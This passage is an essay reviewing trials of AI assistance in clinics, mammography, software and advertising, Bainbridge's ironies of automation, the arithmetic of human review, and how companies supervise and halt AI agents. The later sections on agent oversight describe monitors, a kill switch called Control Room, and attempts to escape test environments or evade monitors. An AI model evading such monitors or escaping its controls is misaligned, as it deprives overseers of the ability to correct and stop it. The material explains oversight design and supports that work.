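*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, health workers with a three-year diploma, to use the clinics' record system with or without GPT-4o. The model checked the notes as the officer typed them and issued a red alert if it classified something as wrong or harmful. Officers could ignore the alert.

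The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. This makes a small benefit possible but a large one unlikely. However, reviewers of 2,000 consultations rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly.

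The officers made limited use of the advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92 per cent of the model's outputs as safe and appropriate or mostly so. Officers followed 195 fully and 573 partly, and did not follow 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. This resembles the result with the kidney doctors, though the panel judged from records while the officer had the patient in the room.

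Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether that difference matters. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans. But other physicians, who had examined and treated the same patients on site, saw little or no improvement when they compared the plans without knowing which was which.

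The results for laboratory testing were also mixed. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more cases of the conditions tested. A written plan can evidently look better without suiting the patient better. This casts some doubt on the higher-rated notes in Kenya and on the scores that language models achieve alone on written cases, where no patient is treated.

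### Which mammograms need a second reader

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram, although the great majority of women screened do not have cancer. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used software to select which mammograms needed a second reading.

The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher. So the trial used the software both to divide the work by case and to advise the radiologists, who still looked at every mammogram.

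*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. The main measure was interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be chance, but the researchers aimed to show that the new arrangement was not much worse. They had set the limit at a rate 20 per cent higher, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 18 per cent higher, so the arrangement passed narrowly.

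Radiologists using AI also found 29 per cent more cancers at screening while doing 44 per cent less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers found by the end of the screening interval that were caught at screening, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Women without cancer were no more likely to be called back.

The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The sensitivity figures and the counts of interval cancers, 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Radiologists working with the software thus found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, most of the extra ones would probably not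 have come to light within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these possibilities.

MASAI measured augmentation but not synergy, because it had no group in which the software read mammograms alone. It also compared one team with another, since the usual arrangement already used two people and the AI replaced most of the second person's work.

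Spanish researchers let software clear low-risk examinations without a radiologist reading them. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes their study of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But radiologists called back 14.8 per cent more women, which was more than the researchers had planned to accept and meant more worry and tests for healthy women.

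An earlier Swedish study did test the software alone. AuntMinnie reports that Karin Dembrower and colleagues found that AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed about as well as two radiologists. If so, AI may be able to replace either reader without much loss, and it is unclear how many additional cancers the remaining radiologist finds.

Other programmes may not get the same results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies of software working alone and puts its accuracy at about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is roughly the chance that the software gives a random woman with cancer a higher score than a random woman without. In a new setting, its accuracy would probably fall between 0.73 and 0.96. Results from national programmes are encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that among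 463,094 women in Germany, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and called back women at a similar rate. The German study was not randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain.

### Writing, advertising and code

When people write or program with AI, it is hard to say who did which part. A person may ask for a draft, rewrite half of it and ask for another. Researchers can still compare the finished work, or the time it took, with that of people working alone.

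In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and they took 19 per cent longer on those tasks. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20 per cent. The trial tested for augmentation in speed and had no AI-alone group. It also showed that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

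METR's follow-up pointed towards a gain in speed, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no gain. By then many developers did not want to work without AI, and some held back tasks they would have disliked doing without it. AI is likely to help most with those tasks, so their absence probably made the tools look less useful than they were. Such trials become harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

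*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, tested whether AI can take the place of a teammate. In the experiment, 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for real products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. The AI clearly augmented their work, but the experiment can't show how much they improved on what the AI would have written by itself, because nobody asked it to produce proposals alone.

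Ju and Aral, in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), compared pairs of people with pairs of one person and one AI agent. The pairs made advertisements, which the researchers ran in the field. The mixed pairs' advertisements had better text but slightly worse images, and the public responded to both kinds about equally. Because the overall result combined a gain where the AI was strong with a loss where it was weak, a company could leave the text to mixed pairs and the images to people. The study compared two kinds of partner, so it did not test whether a person with an agent would do better than either alone.

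Fortune (2025) reports on a study by business professors at New York University and Emory University that compared beauty product advertisements made by human experts, made by experts and edited by AI, and made entirely by AI. Those made entirely by AI raised the click-through rate by 19 per cent. The edited ones were less effective than these, even though having people do the creative part and AI the finishing was close to the division that Vaccaro and colleagues had suggested for creative work. Other ways of sharing the work might have done better, such as having the experts choose among the AI's designs.

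### When the AI is the stronger member

If an AI is better than a person at a task overall, the evidence favours dividing the work between them over having the person review each of the AI's answers. People usually do better with AI advice than alone, but doctors who received it did no better than the AI in any of the three trials that compared them, and in two they did much worse. The doctors' difficulty was deciding when to accept an answer, and dividing the work settles much of that in advance.

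Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases and a person on 70. The AI is right on 78 of the first 80 cases but only 12 of the other 20, while the person is right 70 per cent of the time in both groups. If software can pick out the 20 and send them to the person, the person gets 14 right, and the total rises from 90 to 92. Nobody has to decide whether to overrule the AI. But the gain depends on picking the right cases. If the software instead sent the person 20 cases of which the AI would have got 16 right, the total would fall to 88.

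The evidence for dividing cases between people and AI is weaker than the evidence against having AI advise people. Vaccaro and colleagues found an advantage for division in both reviews, but it was not statistically significant in the first, and they regard it as exploratory in the second. MASAI is a large and well-run trial, but it tested only one form of division, which also included AI advice, and compared it with an arrangement without AI. A direct test would compare three arrangements using the same AI: advising people, dividing the cases with those same people, and working alone. None of the trials described here did all of this.

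The AI's advantage over people at work is also less certain than the medical trials suggest. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, in which the models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons. They won less often when the tasks were more realistic and the people more experienced. Many of the studies used models that are now old. But an AI that does best on tidy written cases may still need someone to notice what the patient has left out.

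Most of these experiments lasted an hour or a day, so they can't show whether people who rely on AI lose the skill that makes their judgment useful, or whether they gradually learn which answers to distrust. They also provide little evidence about rare disasters. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 100,000 patients, ten times as many as they had, to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions. A hospital might reasonably keep a doctor who lowers average accuracy slightly but prevents a few fatal errors, and Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about averages. No trial here was large enough to show that doctors prevent such errors.

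Above all, nearly everyone in these experiments dealt with one case or one piece of work at a time. Someone who gives tasks to several AI agents and checks a sample of their output has a different job. That person can learn something from the doctor trials about judging an answer from a stronger adviser, but not how many answers one person can judge in a day or how to choose which ones to check.

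## Supervising a machine that is usually right

A doctor who asks a language model for a second opinion still has to diagnose the patient, but someone who supervises AI agents mostly reviews work that needs no correction and has to notice the few occasions when it does.

Checking an AI's work also teaches a person less than doing the work. A developer who repairs a fault learns how the code fits together, and each failed attempt corrects a wrong idea. When an agent makes the repair, the developer reviewing it sees only the finished changes and may never find out whether approving them was a mistake.

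Checking work can still be much easier than doing it. Anyone can confirm that a key opens a lock without knowing how to cut a key. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis because its output on images is easier to check. A doctor can look at a spot that software marks on a scan, but checking a diagnosis proposed by a language model takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. No trial has tested this explanation.

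### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined what happens to the operators of industrial plants and aircraft when a machine takes over routine control. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave the operator with the rest, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over if it fails.
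2. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running.
3. Skill fades without practice, and useful knowledge of a process develops only through controlling it and seeing the results.
4. An operator who has not been controlling the process has no up-to-date picture of its state and needs time to form one.
5. People cannot keep their attention on something that almost never happens.
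6. So automation gives the operator a job that only someone in continuous control could do well.

For the third premise, Bainbridge cited studies of plant operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output changed smoothly, while with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a fault or their own handling is causing the swings. On the fourth premise, Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, which an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do.

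Many operators in 1983 had learned by running plants by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on those skills and that later operators would never acquire them. At one plant, operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

The operator's judgment is also a problem. A company installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The machine may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. It is unclear why human judgment should be good enough to overrule those decisions if it was too poor to make them.

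The argument is strongest where the person has to act within seconds or minutes. A developer who suspects a fault in an agent's work can usually spend an hour reading the code, which weakens the fourth premise. The loss of skill and attention doesn't depend on speed. Bainbridge also made an exception for operators who deal with alarms every day, since they stay in practice. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

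All the remedies have drawbacks or limits. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although a simulator can't prepare them for faults that nobody has anticipated. Designers could make the machine decide by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. Making the machine fail more often to keep operators alert would only teach them to distrust it. Requiring them to keep a log does little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

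### Attention and automation bias

Bainbridge based the fifth premise on research that N. H. Mackworth published in 1950. It found that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms must do this kind of watching. But then someone has to notice if an alarm stops working, and people are no better at watching a silent alarm than a display that rarely changes.

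The half-hour limit does not apply directly to people who supervise AI agents, because they usually read a varied stream of plausible work. They are more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

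| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The effect sizes may differ in a clinic, because nothing depended on the readings in the study and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be. Rarer errors would mislead radiologists less often, but might also make them less suspicious of each suggestion.

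The kidney specialists in the GPT-5 trial almost never gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion. They committed to an answer before seeing the model's, which may have protected them.

People can also trust a machine too much when it flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the software failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many software errors. If the result holds more widely, a supervisor who looks only where the software points is less able to catch what it misses.

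Neither distrust of machines in particular nor a short course seems enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. In another experiment in the review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received some wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

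### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used the software, compared with 40.4 per cent when they did not.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how experienced doctors performed without the software after it had become routine. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. In the later period, the 19 doctors also did colonoscopies with AI, which the study left out of the comparison.

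| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower in the later period.

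Doctors were not randomly assigned to AI exposure, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The data run from September 2021 to March 2022 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*), so the study compares different seasons as well as different working conditions. The mix of patients may also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have looked less carefully when the software was off.

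A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

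| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss might therefore last only while doctors are using AI.

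The difference may have other causes. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors. They may have paid it little attention, and a tool that people ignore is unlikely to weaken their skills. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which make up many of the software's extra detections. The less experienced doctors could have improved anyway in the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced group, the confidence interval runs from 24 per cent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 per cent higher, so a moderate loss remains possible.

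Bainbridge's third premise therefore has some support in medicine, but the evidence does not show how large the loss is or how long it lasts. A hospital could check for this loss in its own doctors by regularly measuring how well they work without AI.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and 10 are wrong. A reviewer reads every decision, corrects 6 of the 10 errors (60 per cent) and wrongly objects to about 20 of the 990 good decisions (2 per cent).

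If every objection reverses a decision, 4 of the original errors remain and the reviewer adds 20 new ones. Errors rise from 10 to 24, and accuracy falls from 99 to 97.6 per cent. This happens even though the reviewer is 30 times as likely to object to a wrong decision as to a right one, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1.

Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good decisions to which the reviewer objects. Review improves accuracy only if

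e × c > (1 − e) × f

With c at 0.6 and f at 0.02, this reviewer helps only if the machine is wrong more than about 32 times in 1,000. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the reviewer corrects 0.6 errors on average and raises 20 mistaken objections. Only about one objection in 34 is then valid, compared with about one in four when the machine is wrong ten times in 1,000.

A second check can prevent most of this damage. Suppose another person reviews only the objections, confirming 90 per cent of the valid ones and rejecting 90 per cent of the mistaken ones. The table shows the expected number of errors left in 1,000 decisions.

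| | Machine alone | Every objection reverses a decision | Second person checks objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong 10 times | 10 | 24 | 6.6 |
| Machine wrong once | 1 | 20.4 | 2.5 |

In the first case, two people together improve on the machine, and the second person reads only 26 decisions. In the second case, they still make the results worse, and would avoid doing so only if the second person rejected more than 97 per cent of the mistaken objections. The calculation also assumes that the second person judges independently, since someone who trusts the first reviewer will confirm more of the mistakes.

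Accuracy isn't always the right measure, because some errors do more harm than others. An objection might only delay a payment by a day, while a missed error loses the money. In that case, the first reviewer is worth having even without a second check if a loss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a delay (20 divided by 6). With one error in 1,000, a loss has to be about 33 times as bad. Review therefore makes most sense where the machine often errs or an error is very harmful, and where an objection starts an inquiry instead of settling the matter.

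The 60 per cent catch rate is also unlikely to stay fixed. It may fall as the machine improves, because a reviewer who meets one error in 1,000 decisions has little practice at recognising errors and good reason to expect none. The company may not notice the fall, since a reviewer who approves everything raises no mistaken objections and finishes quickly. The company can check by slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer knows that some errors are planted, the test need not undermine trust in the machine in the way Bainbridge feared.

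### How people supervise agents now

People who supervise AI agents can approve each step, let the agent run and interrupt it, review the finished work, check a sample, or rely on other AI systems to flag cases. The best figures on the first two methods come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. It draws partly on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action.

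Requiring approval for each action keeps a person in the loop, but it becomes impractical in long tasks. At ten seconds per approval, a user would spend 33 minutes approving 200 actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

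Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. This would be a move from being in the loop to being on it. The figures fit that interpretation, but they do not show that experienced users catch more errors. Those users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than people who gave up. Not every interruption is oversight, either. About 32 per cent supplied missing context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

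The agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, which is what the developer with the shipping fault would have needed to choose the repair. Such questions mean the person does not have to watch for every important choice, but they help only if the agent recognises when to ask, and Anthropic cautions that it may not.

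The study estimated how often people were involved in the actions of agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. The estimates were 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude made these estimates and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower, though people may review the work later in ways that Anthropic cannot see.

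Reviewing finished work suits software because a developer can run tests and compare versions before release. Anthropic suggests that people may keep approving each step for longer in fields where checking an output takes the same expertise as producing it. Even in software, someone who reviews only the result may miss what the agent did to produce it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that earlier tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, the company added monitoring of whole runs and gave users a better view of the work and more control over it. Such monitoring can reveal problems in a series of actions that each look harmless.

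Sampling saves more time but finds few individual errors. If a manager with the same 60 per cent catch rate reads 100 of the 1,000 decisions, the chance of finding at least one of the 10 errors is less than half. For a 95 per cent chance, the manager has to read about 430. Sampling is better for estimating how often the machine is wrong, but the manager would object to about 2.6 per cent of the decisions, and treating every objection as correct would produce an estimate more than twice the true error rate.

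Supervisors can do better by looking where errors are likely, and companies now use AI to find those places. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI runs classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) as the model produces it. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its visible reasoning and the full sequence of events. This second check spares people many of the false alarms. An agent may still evade its monitor, so the absence of an alert does not prove that nothing is wrong.

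Warnings of rare events are mostly false unless the warning system is very accurate. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of patients without sepsis. Only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 66 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, and that the model would flag 22 of them along with about 159 patients who did not have it. A doctor who learned to ignore such alerts would usually be right but would sometimes miss a patient in danger.

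### Halting a job

Once a supervisor or a monitor finds a serious problem, someone or something has to stop the work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can limit the harm or alert people in time to intervene. The company's method for halting research jobs is a system called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

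1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, and the job receives an identity number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The model may keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the order, because the system stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room fails, every job loses access to its models. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly write and change the code of individual jobs. A faulty experiment therefore doesn't have to shut itself down correctly. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that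 the rest of the job may keep running without further model output.

OpenAI can now stop an experiment with its models within 35 seconds of receiving the order, but deciding to stop it can take much longer. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives the times for an incident in September, before OpenAI announced Control Room. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The company had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and there was confusion over whether it should stop. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, a delay that a faster switch would have done little to shorten.

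A default action can shorten the decision. Fortune (2026) reported early that September that OpenAI had introduced monitoring tools designed to pause a model automatically if staff could not resolve an alert within 30 minutes. This reverses the sixth of Sheridan and Verplank's levels, under which the machine goes ahead unless a person vetoes it in time. If the supervisor is slow or absent, the work is delayed rather than continuing unchecked. According to the same article, Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and then alerts a person. But the September run shows that a company also has to test whether its defaults work and whether staff know who decides.

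Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable instead. Bainbridge argued that when a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. A training run is close to the simple case, since the main loss from stopping it is time and computing power. An agent halfway through moving a company's customer records is closer to the aircraft, because an abrupt stop could leave some records missing from both the old location and the new one.

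False alarms do harm even in the simple case. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. Without these figures, outsiders cannot weigh the benefits of the stops against the harm from false alarms.

### Oversight without constant attention

Engineers who work on system safety, the design of whole systems to prevent accidents, reply to Bainbridge's argument that if people cannot watch a reliable machine all day, safety should not depend on their doing so. Designers can limit what the machine can do, make its actions reversible, test it beforehand and audit its records afterwards. People then concentrate on a few decisions at times when they can think.

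The developer with the shipping fault could let the agent work on a separate copy of the shop's code, with no access to real payments. The agent could edit any file there, and the developer could undo every edit. The developer would still have to judge the repair before releasing it, but would not need to watch each command.

OpenAI uses strict limits during training. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to find weaknesses in the barriers. Later, when staff and customers give models more access, OpenAI relies more on the models' own behaviour and on other controls. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

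A company can use reversibility to decide which actions a person should review. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who approved only those would see 8 actions in 1,000, which still comes to about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. The method also depends on classifying actions correctly, and on someone noticing a reversible mistake while it can still be undone.

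Anthropic argues on similar grounds against rules that would require a person to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The company sells the agents that such rules would slow down, but the arithmetic of review supports its point when a machine is reliable and its errors do little harm. The arithmetic supports it less when a single action can do great harm, because preventing that harm may justify many mistaken objections.

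Audits can reveal failures that aren't visible in individual cases. The doctors who used the sepsis model saw one alert at a time, so they couldn't have worked out from those alerts that the model missed two-thirds of cases. The outside evaluators could, because they had thousands of records and knew which patients had developed sepsis. For AI agents, the equivalent of those records is a full record of what each agent did. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing such records so that nobody can alter them, and using a system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run.

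Aviation and nuclear power also use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an aim and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. By November, according to Raj, the company required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The protection this gives depends on the quality of the evidence and on who approves the case.

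The system-safety reply moves human work rather than removing it. People still design the limits, choose the tests and investigate the alerts. Bainbridge's first irony was that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble. Several layers of protection also help less if they share a weakness, just as a person who makes the same mistakes as a machine cannot correct them.

Audits and tests also require people who can recognise good work without the machine's help. A hospital checking whether its polyp software is still reliable needs doctors who can find polyps on their own, so it has a reason to schedule some colonoscopies without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift.

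## The argument that people will become managers of AI

Many writers expect that as AI improves, most human work will consist of managerial tasks such as setting limits, choosing tests and investigating alerts. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made a version of this forecast in 1960. Company executives now say this change is already under way. The argument for the forecast depends on four premises, and the last, that AI will need many managers, looks the weakest.

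### From Simon's corporation to agents with a boss

In 1960 the editors of a book asked Simon whether machines would manage the corporation of the future. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) revisits the essay Simon wrote in reply. Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to perform every human function in an organisation. They could not do so by 1985, but his argument that people would keep working even alongside machines that could do everything doesn't depend on the date.

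Simon's reason was comparative advantage, the principle that workers should do what they are relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything. If computers were 1,000 times as fast as bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times as fast as stenographers at taking dictation, he expected companies to employ proportionally fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. If computers were 100 times as fast as executives at making investment decisions but only ten times as fast at handling employees' grievances, executives would handle the grievances and leave the investments to computers.

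Simon expected people to move out of routine production and into design, management and personal service. He also expected less need for managers who supervise other people's work. The remaining managers would plan and handle whatever was not routine.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that controlling AI will become the main human job. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think a growing share of work will consist of controlling AI and specifying its tasks. They see a precedent in factories, where people once did the manual work and now monitor assembly lines, program robots and manage quality checks.

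In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. A second comparison, to a ship's crew, is closer to management. People in a rowing boat both row and steer. Engines took over the rowing, and large ships now have dozens of specialised jobs concerned with where the ship should go and how to get it there.

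Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that people should remain AI's partners rather than become its managers. They oppose building AI that improves itself without human help. They would train AI to work with human researchers on every step of research, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and they expect this to be faster and safer.

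Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) argue in *Your AI agent can be a teammate* that an employee who works with agents is now responsible for directing them, not just using them. BNY, an American bank, introduced its first "digital employee" in 2025, and its chief information officer told Ferrazzi and Smith that accountability always remains with people. Hala Jalwan, who runs the start-up Rivio.ai, said that when an agent takes over a body of work, the human role becomes "more managerial, not less important". Rivio.ai sells agents that do purchasing work traditionally handled by outsourced and offshore teams, so the customer's employee who becomes the agent's manager is probably not one of the people whose work it took over.

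### The four premises

These writers emphasise different parts of the argument, which in full runs as follows:

1. People will remain better than AI at specifying what is wanted and judging the results.
2. Poorly supervised AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.
3. People cannot hand the supervision itself to AI.
4. Supervision takes enough human time to employ many people.
5. So as AI does more of the work, many people will earn their living by managing it.

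Simon's argument doesn't need the first premise, because comparative advantage can give people a job even if machines are better at it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on that premise more heavily. The first three premises don't specify how many people will supervise AI, and they would all hold even if only a thousand people supervised all of it.

### Saying what is wanted and judging the result

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone who has hired an outside firm to write software knows how much of the effort goes into describing what it should do. The keynote divides a software engineer's work into three layers. Deciding covers understanding customers, planning and writing the specification. Executing covers coding and debugging. Delivering covers testing, maintenance, fitting the software into customers' systems and understanding it well enough to answer for it. Narayanan says that AI has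 shrunk only the executing layer, which was perhaps a third of the work, and that the other two may be growing.

According to this argument, AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a feature was worth building. Developers can train a model on checkable tasks by rewarding correct answers, but they have no equally exact way to reward judgment or creativity.

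Langlois gives an older explanation for why people kept such work. Machines need uniform inputs, so companies place people between the machines and an unpredictable world. A professor, for example, turns an untidy essay into a letter grade that the registrar's office can process. Langlois argued that building narrow machines and simplifying their surroundings, as railway companies did by laying tracks, would remain cheaper than building flexible machines. Language models have weakened this argument. The same model can read the essay, answer the student's complaint and write to the registrar, and adapting it to a new task may take only a paragraph of instructions.

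The first premise can also look stronger than it is because people are the authority on their own wishes. A couple who order a new kitchen are the final judges of whether they like it, but a good designer is better at turning their vague wishes into a plan, and may notice first that the fridge door will hit the table. Specifying what someone wants is a skill, and an AI system could become better at it than its customers.

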